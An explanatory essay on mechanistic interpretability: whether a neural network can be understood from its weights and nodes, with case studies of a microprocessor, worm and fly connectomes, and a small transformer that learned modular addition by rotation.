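# Understanding a whole AI system from its nodes, and how local feedback changes the system

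## What it means to understand a network from its nodes

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, into an output through many multiplications and additions. Engineers write the program's structure and the procedure that trains it, but the training sets the numbers inside, called weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that the trained network has millions of weights. Anyone who has the file can read all of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights how a trained network does what it does. They have had clear successes on small networks, but disagree about how far the field can get with large ones.

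### The parts of a network

A node is a unit that receives signals, combines them and passes a result on. In a neural network the node is usually a neuron, and it does very little. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which is the stored strength of that connection, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one alone. The result is the node's activation on that input. Nodes stand in layers, and each layer takes its input from the layers before it. The architecture is the plan of all this: how many nodes there are, which connects to which, and what rule each applies. (Many networks also add a constant to each sum; those constants count as weights here.)

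Most large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a form that makes it easier to analyze. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer adds its result to that list, so the list is a running total, called the residual stream. Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by a layer of ordinary neurons. The attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which copies information from some positions in the text to others. Some of a head's weights determine which positions it copies from, and others determine what it copies and in what form. The neuron layer works on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every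 token that might come next. Attention heads allow this prediction to depend on earlier words. A model with no layers predicts from the current token alone, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but nothing that depends on an earlier word.

These parts are hard to separate. A layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has numbers to carry their results. The individual numbers in the stream also have no special status, since one could rotate the whole space they form, adjust the weights that touch it, and get a model that behaves identically. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from across the field, concludes that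 neurons, heads and layers are not the natural pieces of a network's computation. One reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

### What the weights fix and the activations do not

Training changes a model's weights, but running the model does not. Activations are specific to one input. How strongly each position in a text draws on each other position is also an activation in this sense, because the model computes it anew for every text. An instance is one running copy of a model. Two people who write to the same chatbot at the same moment use two instances with the same weights, each with its own text and activations. If one of them corrects the chatbot, the correction becomes part of that instance's input, but it doesn't change the weights or affect the other instance.

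A very small network shows how much we can learn from each kind of number. Two inputs feed one hidden node, a node between input and output. The node multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. It passes the resulting activation through one more weight to the output. Networks A, B and C share this architecture and differ only in their weights.

| Network | Weights into the hidden node | Weight to the output | On input (1, 1) | On input (1, 0) |
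|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 1 | 2 | hidden 3, output 6 | hidden 2, output 4 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 2 | hidden 3, output 6 | hidden 1, output 2 |
| C | 4 and 2 | 1 | hidden 6, output 6 | hidden 4, output 4 |

Networks A and B have identical activations on the input (1, 1) but give different outputs on (1, 0), so recording every activation on (1, 1) would not be enough to tell them apart. A second recording is enough here because the network is tiny. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs of just ten tokens, which is too many to record. Activations also leave out information, because a node whose sum is negative outputs zero regardless of how negative the sum is. Someone who knows the weights and the architecture, however, can work out the output for any input. *Neural Networks* gives the general rule that, once the architecture of a layered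 network is given, its weights determine the function.

Networks that give the same outputs can still differ at their nodes. The hidden node in C always has twice the activation of the one in A, but the weight leading out of it is half as large, so the two networks give the same output on every input. One therefore can't tell how an activation of 6 affects the output without also knowing the weight leading out of the node.

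In a language model, however, the weights fix only a probability for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates the model in this narrow sense from the system around it, the software that picks a token from those probabilities and may also call other tools. If that software picks at random, two instances can start from the same text and write different replies.

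### Four kinds of understanding

"Understanding the whole network" can mean at least four abilities: simulation, prediction, control and explanation. A person can have some of them without the others.

Simulation means working through the network's arithmetic step by step. Researchers have better access to the network than almost any natural scientist has to what they study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these researchers can measure exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and intervene on any number at any point. But simulation needs no insight, since a clerk with a calculator and unlimited time could do it and learn nothing except the output.

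Prediction means knowing what the network will do on a new input without running it on that input. Regular users of a chatbot can do this fairly often from its past replies, without knowing anything about its nodes. Knowledge of the nodes is most useful for inputs unlike any seen before. Sharkey and colleagues include such prediction in their definition of understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach practical goals such as control. The definition doesn't limit how long the procedure for predicting can be, so a procedure of a billion steps that nobody could follow would satisfy it if it predicted well.

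Control means changing the network and foreseeing the results, including the side effects. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher removes or neutralises a component and observes what changes. If a behaviour disappears, the component mattered to it, but the researcher can't tell from that alone what the component computes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network may have no single correct division into parts, and that researchers should judge any proposed division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. An engineer can also control a network without understanding its parts, by retraining it on new examples. Lillicrap and Kording think that for most alterations the training recipe is far more useful than the trained weights.

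Explanation, the most demanding of the four, requires a description that is much shorter than the list of weights but still captures how the network works. Lillicrap and Kording treat compactness as a condition of understanding and illustrate it with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short description of Go, including the people who write instruction books for it.

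However, a short description is not enough for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the document it encodes but helps nobody understand the document. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that even a zip program has to exploit some structure in the text, so we should ask which structure a compression captures. That seems right, but the difficulty is then choosing which structure an explanation should capture. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) tries to make the standard measurable by scoring explanations on their description length, but concedes that the usual measure of complexity assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which people do not have.

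An explanation can also be short and readable but wrong. Researchers often present an explanation as a circuit, a subset of nodes and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. The faithfulness of a circuit, or of any other proposed explanation, is how closely it reproduces what the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from the stronger standard of explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the steps in between to match. For example, a table of all sums up to 200 and the schoolbook method of carrying digits give the same answers for those sums, but at most one of them can match the steps a given machine uses to add.

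The stronger standard is hard to define precisely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by how closely the intermediate activations agree. On a literal reading of that definition, network C would fail as an account of network A, even though the two differ only in scale. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a criterion for when two interpretations count as equivalent, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Claims to have explained a network therefore need to be checked for which standard they meet.

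### Parts that determine a whole without explaining it

The weights and architecture determine what a network computes, but this doesn't mean that the computation has a short description. Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to doubt that it does for networks with broad abilities, which is that much of what such a network has to store is plain fact about a complicated world. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. No rule generates these facts, so a description that omits them cannot reproduce what the network does. They add that, by 2019, attempts to compress one standard kind of image classifier had mostly stalled at around 100,000 numbers, and that the smaller versions were no easier for people to understand.

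Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that they may be wrong. Their argument also applies more to the full contents of a network than to its methods. A description of how a network looks up a fact does not have to list the facts, just as the rule of alphabetical order fits in one line no matter how long the dictionary is.

Philosophers discuss the gap between determining and explaining as "emergence". *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. These rules and the starting pattern determine everything that happens on the grid. The rules don't include the "glider", a pattern of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, but someone who knows about gliders can predict,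 without updating any cells, that an undisturbed one will move 100 cells in 400 steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and scatters debris and gliders, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run the game.

Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's rules and starting conditions, but only by simulation. By his definition, even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to simulate. He also warns that a simulation can be too detailed for anyone to follow and can hide a simpler explanation at the level of the whole system. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell doubt most claims of emergence in language models. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), they argue that emergence requires such a simpler explanation, a shorter description that still predicts what the system does. For example,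 engineers can calculate the flow of water from its pressure and mass and ignore the molecules.

The two views are compatible if the shorter description exists but the rules of the parts do not lead to it. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that this is normal. Most conceivable data has no concise description, and where one does exist, no general procedure is sure to find the shortest. This result is about arbitrary data, and trained networks are far from arbitrary, because they generalise only to the extent that they pick up regularities in the world. The result therefore does not rule out a short description of a particular network, but it is a reason to expect that people will have to find one by experiment.

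Emergence, in the modest sense that matters for neural networks, is a pattern in the whole that the parts determine but that is hard to predict or describe from the parts alone. This definition makes emergence a matter of degree, unlike Bedau's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* also covers "strong" emergence, which commonly means that the whole has powers its parts do not supply. Strong emergence isn't needed to explain a neural network, since every activation can be calculated from the weights and the input.

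### How training corrects each weight

Training usually starts from random weights. The network runs on an example, and a formula expresses its error as one number, the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes all these values in one sweep from the output back towards the input. Each node receives error signals from the nodes it feeds and passes signals back to the nodes that feed it, in proportion to the weights. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that should lower the loss, and repeats the procedure on the next examples, often millions of times.

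Local feedback is the signal that reaches one node or connection and determines how it changes. "Local" describes where the correction is applied. The size of the correction depends on much of the rest of the network, because the error signal has passed back through all the later layers. Each value in the gradient is also calculated as if the other weights stayed fixed, but all the weights change in the same step. In addition, one weight affects the answers for many inputs. In network A, changing the weight between the hidden node and the output to correct the answer on (1, 0) also changes the answer on (1, 1), whether or not that answer was already right.

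Because such rules are short, Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns before they ask how it works. This is good advice for anyone who wants to know the rule, but a person can know the rule and still not know what a particular correction will do to the network's behaviour elsewhere.

The cases that follow address two questions. The first is how far someone who can read every node, activation and weight can predict, explain and control what the whole network does. The second is how a correction at one node or connection spreads and changes the whole network, and how much of that change anyone can foresee.

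## A chip and a worm whose parts are all known

Many neuroscientists have hoped that they would understand the brain once they had enough data on its parts. Researchers who study artificial networks already have all the data, so it matters to them whether this hope is justified. One test is an early computer chip. Engineers can record it completely and explain how it works. Another test is the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped these neurons and their connections almost completely.

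### Methods from neuroscience applied to a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. A team of hobbyists and engineers had photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated these three games as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each.

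Engineers can also explain how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts that carry it out. These include the registers, which each hold a number, and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would lead towards this explanation.

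They first disabled the transistors one at a time, by locking each in its "on" state, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference. Disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, while 200 transistors stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) No transistor is specialised for a game, though a neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, and whether a game fails without it presumably depends on which instructions that game runs before its first frame. A fourth game would probably have produced a different grouping. Like any ablation, this one showed which transistors each game needed but not what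 those transistors compute. The same caution applies to removing single weights from language models, which a later section covers.

Neuroscientists also describe neurons by their tuning curves, which plot how strongly a neuron responds as some property of the stimulus varies. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted every transistor's rate against the brightness of the pixel that the console had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Jonas and Kording present five of them, and know from the chip's design that none is directly involved in setting brightness. They guess that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game, since a new stage can change both the picture and the computation. Someone who took the tuning as evidence that these transistors set brightness would have to vary brightness separately from everything else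 to discover the mistake, because more recordings of the same game would contain the same coincidence.

The correlations between transistors were misleading in a different way. Jonas and Kording examined 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders and found almost no correlation between most pairs. Yet how often many of them switched together differed greatly from what their individual rates would predict if each worked independently. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong coordination across the group, and neuroscientists often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact. In the chip, it arises from simple switches joined by wires, so the pattern reveals little about what the parts are doing.

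Jonas and Kording used Granger causality to test whether the past activity of one region of the chip helps to predict the future activity of another. The analysis correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. However, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated that two independent parts of the decoder communicate. Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some of which closely tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip adds or follows instructions.

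The test was hard on the methods in some respects. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover little more than the games starting up. Jonas and Kording also used what they call a naive version of each method, and they think removing parts would have been far more informative if they could also have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Even so, they could simulate the chip perfectly and intervene on any part of it. A good explanation existed, but more data of the same kind would not have helped them find it.

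### What the worm's wiring leaves out

Biologists published the first wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986, but *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes the exact relation between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between neurons. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds, mostly at random, and recorded the others. They obtained measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

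In 1,310 of those pairs, about 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The statistical test was strict, so the true number is probably higher. Many pairs with a direct connection in the wiring diagram showed no response, while some neurons responded strongly to others that had no strong route to them. Responses also varied between worms and between repeated trials on the same pair.

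Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network to find out what responses the wiring predicted. The wiring diagram gives the number of contacts between two neurons, but not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. They therefore scaled the strengths from the number of contacts, estimated the signs from gene activity, and took the timing from earlier models. Pairs of neurons with a large simulated response tended to respond more strongly in the worm, but the overall agreement was poor. On the usual scale, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time, the simulation scored below 0. When they instead chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding connections, the fit improved but was still poor.

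Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to neurons they don't touch, which is part of the explanation. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. They found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in normal worms but not in the mutants. These pairs may communicate entirely outside the wiring. For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron where the simulation had predicted none. Those responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

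The wiring predicted responses somewhat better in the mutants than in normal worms, but still poorly, so this chemical signalling accounts for only part of the mismatch. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's assumptions may account for some of the rest. Their worms were also immobilised during recording, and crawled abnormally slowly when free, at 0.02 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for normal worms.

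The measured responses were better than the wiring at predicting which neurons are active together when nobody stimulates them. They improve explanation less than prediction, because each response combines the effects of every route between two neurons without separating them.

### Running a wiring diagram in a body

Despite these gaps, researchers have begun to simulate animals from their connectomes, or complete wiring diagrams. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about 15 of the worm's neurons that control crawling, with input from over 100 others. Once fitted to recordings of real worms, the model reproduces their seemingly random switches between forward and backward movement. The larger simulations are of the fruit fly.

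A simulated animal that moves realistically is weak evidence that the simulation works like the animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, but they call the result biologically meaningless. Videos of simulated fly brains playing computer games are weak evidence too. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind several of these videos and found that most of the simulations he could check don't run a full loop from the senses to movement.

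In the October preprint *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training nothing. They simulated the 172,433 cells in one fly's connectome, kept the settings of an earlier brain model, and linked the network to a body with two fixed rules. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind obstacles. It reached only 18% when they shuffled which neurons connect to which but kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs.

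The network contributes less to the steering than that result suggests. A hand-written rule compares the odour on the left and right and turns the body. The network supplies the "valence", a number that determines whether and how strongly the fly turns towards the odour. In a smaller arena, Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, the brain region that produces this number, and the fly reached none of the three sources. When they then fixed the valence at roughly its normal value, the fly reached all three in each of 20 runs, so for this task a constant could replace the output of about 4,600 neurons. Minnick and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

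Their tests outside the body are more informative about the wiring. They stimulated 15 pathways with known functions, using written criteria for success, and seven passed. In one of these, sugar sensors activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter taste suppressed it. This pass is not fully independent, because the earlier model's builders had set the strength of a synapse, a contact between neurons, to produce the sugar response. Of the other eight pathways, four failed and four worked only in part or under added conditions.

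Minnick and colleagues traced several of these problems to information missing from the connectome. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to activate the motor neuron for the jump, because an electrical connection links the two in a living fly and the connectome includes only chemical connections. The pathway worked once they added the electrical connection by hand. Some steering neurons work by reducing activity in the legs on one side, which has no effect in a network that is already silent. In the part of the brain that stores odour memories, each odour activated 68% of the main cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength brought the figure close to the real range.

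### How far the comparison with AI holds

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that neuroscience and interpretability both face the problem of working out how large numbers of small parts together produce complex behaviour. They recommend the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. For a cash register, one can ask what it computes (sums), by what procedure (such as adding digits and carrying), and with what physical parts (gears or silicon). They think interpretability research has concentrated on the physical parts and neglected what a network computes. Jonas and Kording's results support the advice to work at several levels, since someone who knew that processors add numbers could have searched the chip for an adder.

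But the systems differ in what researchers know about them and can do to them:

| | The chip | The worm | An artificial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | All known | Almost all known | All known |
| Strength and sign of connections | Known from the design | Mostly estimates | All known, in the weights |
| Signals outside the wiring | None | Chemical signals | None |
| Possible experiments | Any, in simulation | Limited, with variable results | Any, exactly repeatable |
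| Design to check an explanation against | Complete | None | Architecture and training code only |

The worm is therefore weak evidence that attempts to understand an AI system from its nodes will fail. Predictions from the worm's wiring failed at least partly because information was missing, whereas the file containing a network's weights and architecture is complete. But in both systems, the strength of a direct connection doesn't reveal one node's total effect on another, because signals also travel by other routes. In a language model, attention changes those routes from one text to the next, so an effect calculated exactly for one text may not hold for another.

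The chip is a closer parallel, because Jonas and Kording had complete data and still drew misleading conclusions from it. Researchers could make similar mistakes with a neural network. A neuron can be active whenever a text is about law without doing anything specific to law, and removing it can ruin a behaviour that it only indirectly supports. But network researchers can choose inputs that isolate a single computation, which Jonas and Kording could not do with three commercial games, and then check whether their conclusions hold on other inputs.

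The harder problem is that a trained network has no design. The chip can be explained briefly partly because engineers planned it as a set of named modules. Training only has to reduce the loss, so a network may contain nothing that corresponds to an adder, or may spread the same work over many neurons that also do other things. Researchers who think they have found an adder have no diagram to check it against, so they have to predict from their explanation what will go wrong when they change particular parts, and then make the changes. This check is easiest in a small network trained on one arithmetic task, because the mathematics suggests which procedures to look for.

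## A small transformer that learned modular addition

Adding two numbers modulo p means dividing their sum by p and keeping the remainder, as on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out the procedure it had learned. Nobody had designed this procedure, but they could recognise it because it uses school trigonometry. Their account is still one of the most complete of any trained network.

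The network has four attention heads, followed by a layer of 512 neurons. Its input is two numbers between 0 and 112 and an equals sign. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 7 comes after 6. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested whether it could add the rest.

### Addition as rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds two of them by adding their angles. It uses several circles, each with a different whole-number frequency k. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/p, where p is 113 and a full turn is 2π. A higher frequency means a larger step from each number to the next.

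The first weights in the network convert a into the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and do the same for b. The attention and neuron layers then combine the two points. If x is the angle of a and y is the angle of b, two identities give the coordinates of their sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

These identities require the network to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies what it copies by a strength that also depends on the input. Two of the four heads help form these products, while the other two mainly amplify the signal.

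Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c with cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). The score is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. This step needs only a weighted sum, because the weights can store the cosine and sine of each candidate's angle.

For example, let p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and k = 1, so that each number is 72° further around the circle than the last. The number 3 is at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 is at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The identities give the sum a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which puts it at 144°, the position of 2. The scores for c = 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. The highest is for c = 2, which is correct because 3 + 4 = 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

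With 113 numbers, a single circle separates the candidates poorly. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. At frequency 35, that candidate scores −0.990, so its two scores add up to almost zero, while the right answer's add up to 2. The network adds the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the same clock-like addition on several circles that spin at different speeds.

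### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues looked for the circles in the weights, because correct answers alone could not confirm this account. They used Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the weights that convert the numbers into coordinates, and the later layers used five of these. The weights from the neurons to the scores were almost entirely a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the total size.

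The activations had the same structure. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in activation across all input pairs. The formula for the final scores accounted for 95% of their variation.

The ablations were the strictest test. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values their formulas predicted. The loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change, so the formulas must capture most of what those neurons contribute. This goes well beyond Jonas and Kording's ablations of the chip, which showed only whether a game needed a given transistor.

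### Grokking

The network learned this procedure late. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on most others, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues had discovered this pattern and named it grokking in *Grokking* (2022). In their most extreme example, division modulo 97, their network was almost perfect on its training examples within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the others. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), researchers soon found grokking in simpler networks too, though some had suspected that it occurred only in transformers.

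From the outside, grokking looks like a sudden discovery. Nanda and colleagues looked for progress measures, quantities that change more smoothly than the visible jump, begin to change before it, and have a causal link to it. They defined two. The restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in its scores. The excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when they remove those five and keep the rest. A network that has only memorised its examples should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss, and a network that adds by rotation should show the opposite. The two measures divide the training into three phases:

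| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Changes inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Excluded loss falls along with training loss; restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, weights shrink |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling, weights shrink sharply |

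The network therefore built the rotation procedure gradually, over thousands of passes. Its test results hardly changed during that time because its memorised answers were still interfering on unseen pairs. The test results jumped when training removed the memorised answers.

Weight decay, a rule that makes every weight slightly smaller at each step, removed the memorising components. Both memorising and rotating give the right answers on the training pairs, but rotating needs smaller weights, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Each weight received one correction from the gradient and another that depended only on the weight's own size. Neither correction had anything to do with circles, but together they reorganised the whole network. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never grokked. The amount of data also mattered. With 60% of the pairs or more, the network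 generalised immediately, and with 20% or less, it had still not generalised after 40,000 passes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports further support for this explanation. Varma and colleagues described grokking in 2023 as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, and correctly predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or go back to memorising when it continues training on too few examples. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, were able to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks. The delay is therefore a result of how the network is trained as well as what it learns. (A later section covers abrupt learning in language models.)

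Progress measures have so far been better at explaining a jump than at forecasting one. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

### The clock and the pizza

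Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks trained on this task can learn different procedures. They call the rotation procedure the clock algorithm. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them, so that every head drew equally on both numbers, whatever the numbers were. These networks could not use attention to multiply. They still learned to add perfectly, but many used a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm.

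The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on circles, but then it averages the two points. In the example with p = 5, the numbers 3 and 4 are at 216° and 288°, so their average lies inside the circle in the direction of 252°. The numbers 0 and 2, which have the same sum modulo 5, are at 0° and 144°, so their average lies in the opposite direction, at 72°. In general, the averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. The neurons then double the angle of the average. Doubling 252° gives 504°, which is the same as 144°, and doubling 72° also gives 144°, the position of 2.

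*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the clock has to multiply coordinates of the two inputs, while the pizza's first step only adds them. Ordinary neurons can also do the doubling easily. It needs little more than absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two neurons that replace negative sums with zero can together produce an absolute value.

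The pizza algorithm has a weakness, however. If two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. In the formula, this appears as an extra factor of |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, which shrinks all the scores. For p = 5 and k = 1, the scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, for 3 + 4 or 0 + 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
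| Pizza, for 3 + 4 | −0.65 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| Pizza, for 0 + 2 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

Both algorithms output 2 every time, but the pizza's margin on 0 + 2 is so small that a little noise could change the answer. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in a network with fixed attention. When they kept only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of pairs right and failed at particular distances between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. With single circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

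They also trained networks with attention partly fixed. As the share of normal attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some seemed to use both at once.

Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks used neither method. Among the one-layer transformers that added perfectly, only 34% placed their numbers on clean circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The test for a clean circle was strict, so some of the rest may have narrowly failed it, but in others the numbers lay along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these networks unexplained. Nanda and colleagues had concluded that every network they trained with weight decay that generalised used some version of rotation, but they had examined far fewer networks, all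 with normal attention. An explanation of one network is therefore only a hypothesis about others, even those that do the same task with perfect accuracy.

### Explanations as proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose judging how complete an explanation of a network is by using it to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible input also proves this and requires no understanding of the network, but that proof is very long. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it covers many inputs with a single argument. The proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so the accuracy it can guarantee is lower when the explanation is poor.

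Gross and colleagues tried this on an easier task than modular addition. They trained 151 small transformers without a neuron layer to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that the attention head draws more strongly on larger numbers and copies what it draws on. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy across all 16.8 million inputs. A proof that treated the network's main paths separately guaranteed 95.3% accuracy with about four million times less computation than running every input. Another proof used more of the explanation and needed 16 times less computation than the first proof, but it guaranteed only 70.2%.

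The guarantees fell because the weights contain small irregularities that fit no description. These have little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the worst way. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but the effect of the irregularities is hard to bound. Even so, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, whichever technique produced it.

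Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied this standard to modular addition and found that earlier work had described the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues, for example, had run every input to confirm that the neurons double the direction.

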